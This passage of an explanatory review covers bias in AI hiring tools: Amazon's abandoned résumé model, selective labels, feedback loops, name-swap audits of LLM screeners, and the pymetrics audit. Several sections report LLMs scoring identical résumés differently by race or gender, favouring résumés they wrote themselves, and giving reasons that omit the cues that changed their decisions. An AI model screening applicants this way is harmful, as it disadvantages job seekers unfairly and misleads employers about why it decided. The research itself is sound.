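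Besides showing gender bias, the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. The sources said Amazon shut the project down when the results were almost random. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project. One source said a much reduced version was still used for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again with a focus on diversity.

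The sources said that Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates" and did not elaborate, though it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if recruiters looked at the rankings without using them to evaluate candidates, but a recruiter who sees a low score may be influenced by it anyway.

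Retellings often omit this uncertainty. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies that the company regularly used the tool. Li and colleagues write that Amazon drew criticism for using an algorithm that penalized the term. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman writes that the tool disadvantaged candidates from certain women's colleges. The tool did give their résumés lower scores, but the Reuters report contains no selection rates for men and women and identifies nobody who lost a job because of the tool. The report also does not support the common claim that the tool made Amazon's hiring decisions.

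The case is good evidence that a model can learn to penalize signs that an applicant is a woman, and that engineers may find it hard to be sure they have fixed the problem. The company looked for bias, found it within about a year of starting work, and eventually gave up on the tool.

### Selective labels

An employer who distrusts its managers' past decisions might train a model on job performance instead. But the employer has performance data only for the people it hired. In the worked example, those are 60 of the 200 applicants, including 20 of the 50 qualified women. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which applicants have a label, here a performance record, for the model to learn from.

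A company can lack outcome data for most of its applicants. Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, so it had no interview results for them. Only 10% of its interviews ended in a hire, so it had performance records for far fewer applicants than it interviewed.

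*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on data about the people hired by biased managers can develop the opposite bias. Suppose managers interview applicants and give each a mental score from 0 to 100, which predicts performance accurately but is never written down. All the applicants have the same degree, and the scores of both Black and white applicants are spread evenly over that range. The managers hire white applicants who score at least 60 but Black applicants only if they score at least 80. The white people they hire then average 80 and the Black people 90, so a model that learns from these hires to predict performance from degree and race will rate Black applicants higher than white ones. If the managers had set an even higher threshold for Black applicants, the model would favor Black applicants more.

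Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It depends on managers knowing something useful that is missing from the data, and on the employer measuring new hires' performance fairly. If supervisors underrate Black employees, label bias returns and may cancel the reversal. The model can also be inaccurate even when the bias reverses. In this example, it overestimates both groups, whose true average is 50.

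Whether a model learns the managers' bias also depends on how the developer treats the people who were not hired. A model that predicts the managers' decision learns their bias, and so does a model that predicts performance if the developer records a zero for everyone the managers turned away. Pymetrics used current employees as its examples of success, which comes close to predicting the decision. Rambachan and Roth illustrated the difference with New York police records of over 350,000 pedestrian searches. They made the searches in their training data progressively more biased against Black people. As the bias increased, models that predicted whether a search would find contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models that predicted the decision to search put more there. Their result for hiring remains theoretical.

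Barocas and Selbst described another way that underrepresentation can bias a model, even if every label is correct. If only a few older employees do a job, and those who excel have different backgrounds from the successful younger majority, the model will mostly learn what success looks like among the young. It may then undervalue good older applicants.

### Feedback

Once an employer starts using a model, its recommendations affect the data used to train the next one. Suppose 200 similar people apply in the second year of the worked example, and the managers interview only the 50 men whom the model recommends and hire 40 of them. Over the two years, they have hired 80 of 100 qualified men and 20 of 100 qualified women. A model retrained on both years still predicts 0.8 for the men, but its prediction for the women falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A model trained on the second year alone would predict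 zero for the women.

The biased model also appears to become more accurate. Its recommendations match 190 of the 200 decisions in the second year, or 95%, because it determined most of them. A model that recommended every qualified person would match only 140, or 70%. The gap between the two models on this test has grown from 5 percentage points to 25, although neither has become better at identifying qualified people.

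An employer can interrupt this process by occasionally interviewing people the model would not choose. Li and colleagues compared a standard model, which selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed, with one that added a bonus for uncertainty. If two applicants both had a predicted chance of 30%, but the company had interviewed hundreds of people like the first and only a handful like the second, the uncertainty bonus would favor the second applicant. The researchers updated both models with the results as they came in.

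| Who selects the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard model would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees to less than half of the recruiters' share, while finding far more people whom the company wanted to hire. Adding the uncertainty bonus made the model slightly worse at finding such people but raised the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees to more than double the recruiters'. The model had no diversity target, and Black and Hispanic applicants still gained when the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from it. Both models also chose more women than the recruiters had, so a model trained on past outcomes does not necessarily disadvantage every underrepresented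 group.

These figures come from a simulation on old applications. When a model picked someone the company had never interviewed, Li and colleagues had to estimate the outcome from similar applicants who had been interviewed. They also defined a good applicant as one the company would hire, so any bias among its interviewers remains in the label. The few performance ratings they could obtain were consistent with the hiring results, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

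### When a model copies bias and when it averages it away

In the worked example, a model trained on the biased decisions recommended no women when it had a proxy for gender, but recommended every qualified person when it had none. Without a proxy, the managers' low hiring rate for women and higher rate for men combine into a single rate of 0.6, which is above the cut-off. This result also depends on the records describing men's and women's qualifications equally well. If qualified women's résumés made them look weaker than equally qualified men, the model could still rank them lower without a proxy for gender.

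A model can sometimes reduce bias even when it has a proxy. Cowgill's explanation depends on noise, meaning variation in human decisions that is unrelated to the candidates, such as a recruiter's mood or which recruiter happens to open the file. For example, a recruiter might repeatedly choose which of two kinds of candidate to interview. The stronger kind passes the interview 60% of the time and the weaker kind 30%, but the recruiter is biased toward the weaker kind. The data record only who passed, so a person who never got an interview looks the same as one who failed.

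If noise leads the recruiter to pick the stronger candidate 40% of the time, stronger candidates have a recorded success rate of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and weaker candidates have a rate of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A model trained on these records will always choose the stronger candidate. But if the recruiter picks the stronger candidate only 25% of the time, the rates are 0.15 and 0.225, and the model will always choose the weaker one. Stronger candidates then lose even the occasional interviews that the inconsistent recruiter gave them. The model improves on the recruiter here if the stronger candidate gets more than a third of the interviews. The larger the real difference in quality, the less noise is needed for the model to improve on the recruiter.

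Some bias remains even in the favorable case. In the records, the stronger candidates appear 1.33 times as likely to succeed, when they are really twice as likely. Cowgill shows that the distortion disappears only if recruiters choose at random, which no employer does. He also assumes that what recruiters know but the data omit is pure noise, whereas Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal requires it to be informative. Which assumption is more accurate will vary by employer. Cowgill later tested his argument in a field experiment.

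Whether it helps to delete race or gender from the data depends on where the bias is. Stucchio simulated students whose college grades reflected their ability but whose admission tests scored Black students too low. When the data included race, an ordinary regression added points for Black students, which offset the unfair tests. Without race, the regression could not make this correction. The correction depends on the grades being unbiased. When the outcome is itself biased, as the hiring decisions are in the worked example, including race lets the model repeat that bias.

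Blum and Stangl use group membership, even when the labels are biased, by requiring the model to satisfy a condition called equal opportunity. In hiring, this means the model must recommend equal shares of the men and the women whom managers hired in the past. The biased model in the worked example fails because it recommends all 40 of the men the managers hired and none of the 20 women. Recommending nobody satisfies the condition and matches 70% of past decisions. Recommending every qualified person also satisfies it and matches 80%, the most that any model meeting the condition can match. The developer can therefore find the right model by choosing the one that meets the condition and best fits the biased data, without knowing which rejections were unfair.

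This works only under certain conditions. Blum and Stangl assume that the same share of each group is truly qualified, that the data are unlimited, and that the advantaged group is large enough. If the women's figures were unchanged but only 10 qualified men had applied and the managers had hired 8 of them, the best permitted model would reject everyone.

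## Do large language models judge identical résumés differently by race or gender?

LLMs often give different answers about identical résumés when only the name changes, even if they haven't been trained on an employer's past hiring decisions and so can't be copying its managers. The favored group depends on the model and the task. In the largest recent comparison, the oldest model favored White and male names, while newer ones favored Black and female names or showed no clear preference.

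### How an LLM can be biased without hiring records

A developer first trains an LLM to predict text. If the training text mentions men more often alongside careers and women more often alongside families, the model picks up that pattern. *Bias in AI systems* (2026) describes a common way to measure such associations, the Word Embedding Association Test. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a longer text, and texts with similar uses or meanings get similar numbers. For each name w, the test calculates:

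s(w) = average similarity of w to career words − average similarity of w to family words

The researcher subtracts the female names' average score s from the male names' average and divides the difference by the standard deviation of s across all the names. A result of zero means no association. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) used tests of this kind and found large gender associations, of 1.01 to 1.45 standard deviations.

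The developer then has people score or compare the model's answers, and trains it further to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. If raters mark down answers that seem unfair to women or minorities, this training can weaken the associations the model learned from text, or overshoot and reverse them. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), written by researchers who tested five models, suggests the training on text and the training on human ratings as likely causes of the bias they found. They did not compare a model before and after the human ratings, so this remains a hypothesis.

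### The paired-résumé test

In a paired-résumé test, researchers make two copies of a résumé, change only a signal of race or gender, and compare the responses. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known early example, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones.

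Gao and colleagues asked LLMs to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give each applicant a phone screen. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, evaluated 24,024 pairs of applicants. In 953 pairs, only the applicant with the White-sounding name got a yes, and in 443, only the one with the Black-sounding name did. Both applicants got the same answer in the other pairs, so the gap in "yes" rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

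A difference in qualifications, such as forklift licenses, could explain a gap in selection rates, but it can't explain this gap because both applicants have the same qualifications. However, no employer acted on the model's results. The researchers chose the résumés, the instructions and the model, and a real employer might choose differently, set another cut-off or have a recruiter review the results.

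An employer can screen applicants with an LLM in two main ways. The employer can use the model to convert the job description and every résumé into embeddings, then pick the résumés closest to the description, without the model writing an answer. Or the employer can ask a chatbot to score each applicant or make a decision.

### Ranking résumés by similarity

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested the first method. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and three embedding models built on Mistral-7B, a small model whose internal numbers are public. They added names typical of Black men, Black women, White men or White women to the résumés, then selected the 10% most similar to each job description. With three models and nine occupations, they had 27 tests for each comparison:

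| Groups compared | Tests favoring the first | Tests favoring the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

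Black men did worst, which neither the race result nor the gender result would show alone. Each percentage is the share of tests in which one group was favored by a statistically significant margin, however small, so the 85.1% does not mean that the models chose White applicants 85% of the time.

The race result also depends on how common the names are. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they repeated the tests with equally frequent names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in only 22.2%. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was. This makes the study weaker evidence that the models had learned a stereotype about Black workers, though applicants with rare names could still be disadvantaged.

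### Asking a chatbot to judge applicants

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned names and qualifications at random rather than making matched copies, so each group was equally qualified on average. After adjusting for the remaining differences, they found that GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower.

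These differences matter mainly near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. Comparing Black and White applicants by race alone would have missed most of this, because the women's advantage nearly offset the men's disadvantage, leaving a difference of 0.07 points. In the later version of the study that VoxDev describes, all five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

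Other researchers have also found an advantage for women. *JobFair* (2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format with male and female names. The résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale when they had female names. The difference was significant for four of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of them.

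Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model with little bias in a simple test can be biased in a more realistic one. They told models not to discriminate and asked whether to interview each applicant. With a short prompt, the models recommended Black and White applicants at almost the same rate. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and the description of its culture on its careers page. With Meta's details, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap for the smaller Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favored Black over White applicants and women over men.

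The bias was about as large after the researchers removed phrases in Meta's text about welcoming people from all backgrounds, so those phrases do not seem to explain its direction. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap in one setup, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tests a model with a short prompt and then adds its own company description could therefore be relying on a result that no longer applies.

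A recruiter would not have noticed the bias by reading the model's reasons, which sounded ordinary. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender signal changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### What is known about newer models

Gao and colleagues compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using the same prompt. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points and male names by 1.92. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favored White names and nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Of the 12 later models with gender results, ten favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap.

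GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected an older pro-White bias, then moved toward neutrality as their methods matured. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but others don't. Claude 3 Haiku had no significant racial gap, while the later Claude Haiku 4.5 favored Black names by 0.70 points. The recent models Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1 also favored Black names, by 1.04 and 1.60 points. The evidence for the older bias in this comparison also comes from a single model.

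None of the audits in this section includes a model released after April 2026, so they can't show how the leading models of late 2026 behave. Gao and colleagues also turned off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning, which an employer might leave on.

### Why the results disagree

Different models behave differently, but even results for models called GPT-3.5 conflict:

| Study | What GPT-3.5 had to produce | Who got the better result |
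|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | A score from 0 to 100 | Women |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone screen | Men |

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 and four other older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, with male and female versions of each. All five models gave higher average estimates for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what employers pay, so a model could reproduce the real pay gap without rating women as less able.

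Results can also depend on whether the model is asked for a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer. A scoring system can give two equally qualified applicants the same score, but a ranking has to put one first, and a slight preference for certain names may decide which. A yes-or-no answer depends on where the model sets the cutoff. Even studies of the same model version have reached opposite conclusions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) describes one that found extensive gender and racial bias in a version of ChatGPT 3.5 and another that found neither.

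The wording of the job ad can change the result too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Ads with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" led to lower scores for women, and ads with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" led to lower scores for candidates who weren't White. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the opposite direction, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi used a different setup. Their prompts stated each candidate's race or gender outright, and their models were small enough to run on a home computer. The gender experiment also changed the job titles, so the wording may not explain the whole effect.

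Researchers also signal group membership in different ways. In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the male and female versions differed in how they described the candidates as well as in their names. One woman was an "understanding" people manager, while her male counterpart was a "technical" lead. On a sample of 300 résumés, the researchers tested these descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. The male-typed descriptions raised the salary estimates of all four models they analyzed. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimates of three models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but of only one when it played a senior expert with fairness training.

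A name may also matter less than how a person speaks or writes. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had two models score anonymized interview transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 UK job seekers. The Indian transcripts scored lower, but changing the names in them to signal another gender, caste or region made no significant difference. The lower scores could partly reflect weaker answers, because these were real interviews with different people and the Indian job seekers were all students aged 18 to 23. Keita and colleagues cite a study of dialect in which African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs.

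A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 of these favored the Black name and 1,460 the White name, leaving a gap of only three percentage points. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in nearly a million résumé summaries. Changing the name barely affected the facts in a summary, but it occasionally changed how favorably the model described the applicant's fit for the job. These changes didn't consistently disadvantage any group, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss them.

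### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now use an LLM to write or polish their résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested what happens when an employer uses the same model to judge them. Several LLMs wrote their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widespread, then compared these versions with the originals.

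After the researchers controlled for content quality, the major models showed a bias of 67% to 82% toward their own résumés over human-written ones (zero would mean no preference). The models favored their own résumés over other models' less consistently. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own over those by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, while GPT-4o did not consistently favor its own over another model's.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. A test that changes only the name on a résumé can't detect this preference, because both copies were written by the same person or model. Xu and colleagues did not measure race or gender, but if one group uses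 these tools less often, the preference could disadvantage that group.

### Models that look fair because they cannot judge

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight widely used AI platforms, first with matched résumés and then with résumés that did not fit the job or were stuffed with keywords. Some models showed racial or gender bias, which varied with the job and the combination of race and gender. Several others that had seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant. A tool that gives every applicant the same score has no racial or gender gap, but it is useless for hiring. Webster calls mistaking such results for fairness the "Illusion of Neutrality".

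An employer could easily overtrust such a model, because its fairness score would be genuine but would not measure whether it can identify a suitable applicant. Karvonen and Marks encountered this problem when they told Claude 4 Sonnet to be highly selective. It rejected nearly everyone, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between groups, and they used an older Claude model for that experiment instead.

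Before adding names, Wilson and Caliskan confirmed that their models rated résumés from the right occupation as more similar to a job description than résumés from other occupations. This shows that the models could recognize a relevant field, but not that they could identify the best candidate within it.

### Attempts to remove the bias

The easiest fix is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. This worked in Karvonen and Marks's simple setup but failed once they added realistic details. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender, and found no meaningful reduction in bias overall. The standardized effect fell from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B.

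Removing the name worked much better and eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women. But the software replaced each name with a placeholder for a private person, and GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the resulting prompts. Other details can still reveal a person's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examined anonymized résumés with subtle cultural markers, and Hoffstedde and colleagues report that cues such as hobbies and languages can bring bias back. Karvonen and Marks found that membership in an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, could also change a model's decisions.

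Simple fixes worked better on self-preference, a model's bias toward résumés it wrote over human-written ones. Xu and colleagues reduced this bias by 17% to 63% by telling models to ignore who had written a résumé, or by combining a model's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own text.

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading. They averaged these numbers for inputs about Black people and for inputs about White people, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. For one such direction, the edit is:

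v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the model's activity at some point, u is the direction, and v·u measures how far the activity lies along it. The value b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If inputs about White people averaged 3 and inputs about Black people averaged 1, b would be 2, and the edit would set the value along u to 2 for every input. This would remove the difference along that direction and keep the rest of the model's activity.

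The researchers applied the edit throughout four open models. The edit always brought the gap in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points, and typically below 1, even in the realistic setups where instructions had failed. It also reduced the bias from college names, although the researchers had found the directions using separate, artificial examples. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

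The experiments covered only Black and White applicants, and men and women. An employer also needs access to the model's internals to make the edit. Companies that sell access to closed models such as GPT-4o do not provide this, so employers using these models would have to rely on the developer to make the edit.

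## What has been measured in hiring tools in actual use?

Researchers need a vendor's records to learn what happens to real applicants, because tests with swapped names cannot show this. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues data on 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company had no right to veto what they published.

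Overall, the tool recommended Black applicants nearly as often as White ones, but for some jobs it recommended them far less often. Several field experiments suggest that recruiters often would not have been fairer.

### What pymetrics did to prevent bias

The pymetrics games measured traits such as processing speed, risk-taking, trust, altruism and planning ability. The models used only gameplay data, which contains no names, colleges or hobbies that could act as obvious proxies for gender or race.

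Pymetrics also aimed to remove bias from every model it built. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics' own researchers then published selection rates for its recommendations as a whole and reported no gap that would call for scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues found a similar result when they pooled their data. The tool recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. An employer who knew these results would have had good reason to trust the tool.

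### How pooling hides a gap

People apply for particular jobs, though, and the 1978 guidelines applied the four-fifths rule to each job separately. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Job B | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
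| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

Black applicants for job B are half as likely to pass as White applicants. White applicants for job A also have grounds for complaint, because their impact ratio is 60 / 90 = 0.67. In the pooled figures, both groups have a 60% pass rate.

Pooling can also hide a gap when nothing cancels it out. If nine equally popular jobs pass 60% of both groups, and a tenth passes 60% of White but only 30% of Black applicants, the pooled rates are 60% and 57%. The impact ratio is 0.95, although the tenth job's is 0.5. The pymetrics data probably look more like this second example, because very few positions showed adverse impact against White applicants:

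| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 | 5.32% | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 | 0.46% | 0.82% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants were about a tenth of those tested, but they received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. This may be partly because a gap of a given size is easier to confirm in a large pool. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the group with the highest selection rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

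The researchers' own news summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions, while 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one.

Among hundreds of tested positions, some will cross the threshold by chance. The table therefore uses a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6% of those tested. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected count may matter just as much for enforcement, because an agency can investigate a single employer without testing all the others.

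After the correction, adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 2 of 64 sales positions and 8 of 48 computer and mathematical positions. Even grouping positions by occupation usually hid the problem. For computer and mathematical jobs as a whole, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. An auditor who combines several employers' data, as New York City's guidance appears to allow, could easily miss the positions where the gap is large.

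### Little sign of a gender gap

Pymetrics' tool recommended 55.1% of women's applications and 55.7% of men's. Of the positions tested separately, 17 (1.75%) showed adverse impact against women, and one showed it against men. Pymetrics' models thus did not repeat the pattern Amazon's engineers found in their résumé models.

When Bommasani and colleagues grouped applicants by both race and gender, 56 positions showed adverse impact against Black women and 71 against Black men. The 56 positions received 43.84% of Black women's applications, and the 71 received 35.43% of Black men's. Both shares are higher than the 25.87% for all Black applicants, partly because the adverse impact ratio compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate in any group. With more and smaller groups, that highest rate is more likely to be high by chance. The researchers interpret the disparities as following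 race among both women and men.

### What the pymetrics data cannot show

Because so many applicants gave no race, the analysis for Black applicants covers fewer than half of the 1,746 positions. The results for the other 974 could be better or worse. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city in the data, so the American racial categories on the form may not have suited all of them.

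The data show whom the tool recommended, not who was hired. Bommasani and colleagues did not know how each employer used the scores, and some employers divided applicants into finer tiers than "recommend" and "do not recommend". This matters less for rejections, since applicants the tool did not recommend were very unlikely to advance.

A more serious gap is that nobody tested whether the scores predicted performance. The study can therefore identify positions worth investigating, but it can't show which of them involved unfair treatment.

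The results also come from one vendor's games, so they may not apply to tools that read résumés. They provide no evidence about LLMs, which pymetrics did not use to score anyone.

### Rejected everywhere

Someone who fails one employer's screen can usually try another employer, but if both use the same vendor, the second decision may not be independent of the first. Bommasani and colleagues use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. They asked whether it leads to systemic rejection, in which a person is turned down for every position they applied to.

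Some people will be unlucky everywhere even if employers decide independently, so the researchers needed a baseline. If a person applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the chance that independent decisions would all go against them is:

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If three positions have recommendation rates of 60%, 50% and 70% and the decisions are independent, we would expect 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%, of the people who apply to all three to be rejected for all of them. If the actual share is much higher, the decisions are correlated.

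In the pymetrics data, applicants were rejected from every position they applied to more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If four independent decisions each rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% would be rejected from all four. For every number of applications the researchers examined, the share of people rejected from every position also exceeded a baseline calculated from each position's actual selection rate.

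The study's best-known figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed at all ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4% is about 20 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. Most applicants, 84%, applied to just one pymetrics position, so the data can't show how they would have fared at others.

One cause of the correlation is that pymetrics kept each person's gameplay for 330 days and reused it for new applications. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, so playing them badly once could affect a person's later applications during that period. In 42 cases, different companies shared the same model, which guaranteed an applicant the same score at each of them, but few people applied to two such companies.

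### Is monoculture to blame?

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systemic rejection also happens without a shared vendor, using data from the largest correspondence study of US employers. For that study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and other key details as coming from one person. If employers had decided independently, 57.7% of the "people" with two applications would have received no callback, and the actual figure was 58.2%. The expected and actual figures were similarly close overall.

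This comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in quality, whereas Kline and his coauthors designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. A person with poor skills may fail at ten companies even if ten careful recruiters judge them separately, and the independence baseline would count that as excess rejection. The two data sets also differ because the correspondence study covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks, which are rarer than passes.

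In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. All 939 passed at least 52 models, but people don't apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with those that had actually assessed them, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

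Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether firms' use of the same algorithm harms job seekers as a whole. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is fixed too. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and both use an algorithm that ranks Ana first, Ben second and Carl third. The first firm hires Ana, so the second hires Ben, and Carl is left out. If the firms used different algorithms, Ben might be left out instead, but there would still be one person without a job.

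Pymetrics used a pass mark rather than a ranking, so the example does not describe its process exactly. The argument still applies to the labor market, because when a tool turns down one person at ten companies, those companies normally hire other people. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, has argued elsewhere that the people turned down lose the chance to have a human consider them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is worth little to someone who never gets the job.

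Their argument is less reassuring about groups. They accept that if every available algorithm ranked all members of a group at the bottom, a shared algorithm would exclude the whole group, while a mix of algorithms might not. Under other assumptions, the mix is riskier. They also argue that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes depend on one algorithm. The pymetrics study partly supports this. Researchers could find the pattern because one company held all the records, but they needed that company's consent.

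### How human recruiters compare

The researchers had no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the tool, so the study doesn't show that hiring tools "increase racial bias", although Stanford HAI says it does. If the recruiters would have passed over even more Black applicants without the tool, it reduced the bias despite its adverse impact.

There is plenty of evidence that recruiters discriminate. Kline and his coauthors found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names at 7% of the positions in their correspondence study. That figure and the 10.62% from pymetrics measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the algorithm was worse. The 7% reflects a response to race because the applicants were equally qualified, while the 10.62% comes from real people whose suitability nobody measured. Some employers in the correspondence study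 may also have used screening software, so the 7% may not reflect human decisions alone.

In a 2017 meta-analysis of many such field experiments, the sociologist Lincoln Quillian and others found no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time. Some of the discrimination happens before a recruiter has formed a considered opinion. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in Eastern Europe in which hiring managers paid less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names, and a study of software engineering jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. They also quote a recruiter at an elite firm who favored an applicant for playing squash, a bias similar to that of the model that favored lacrosse players named Jared.

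The usual remedies have a mixed record. Putting women on hiring committees can hurt female applicants, according to one of the studies that Li and colleagues review. Exercises against bias have worked in laboratories, but there is less evidence that they work in companies.

### Letting an algorithm choose whom to interview

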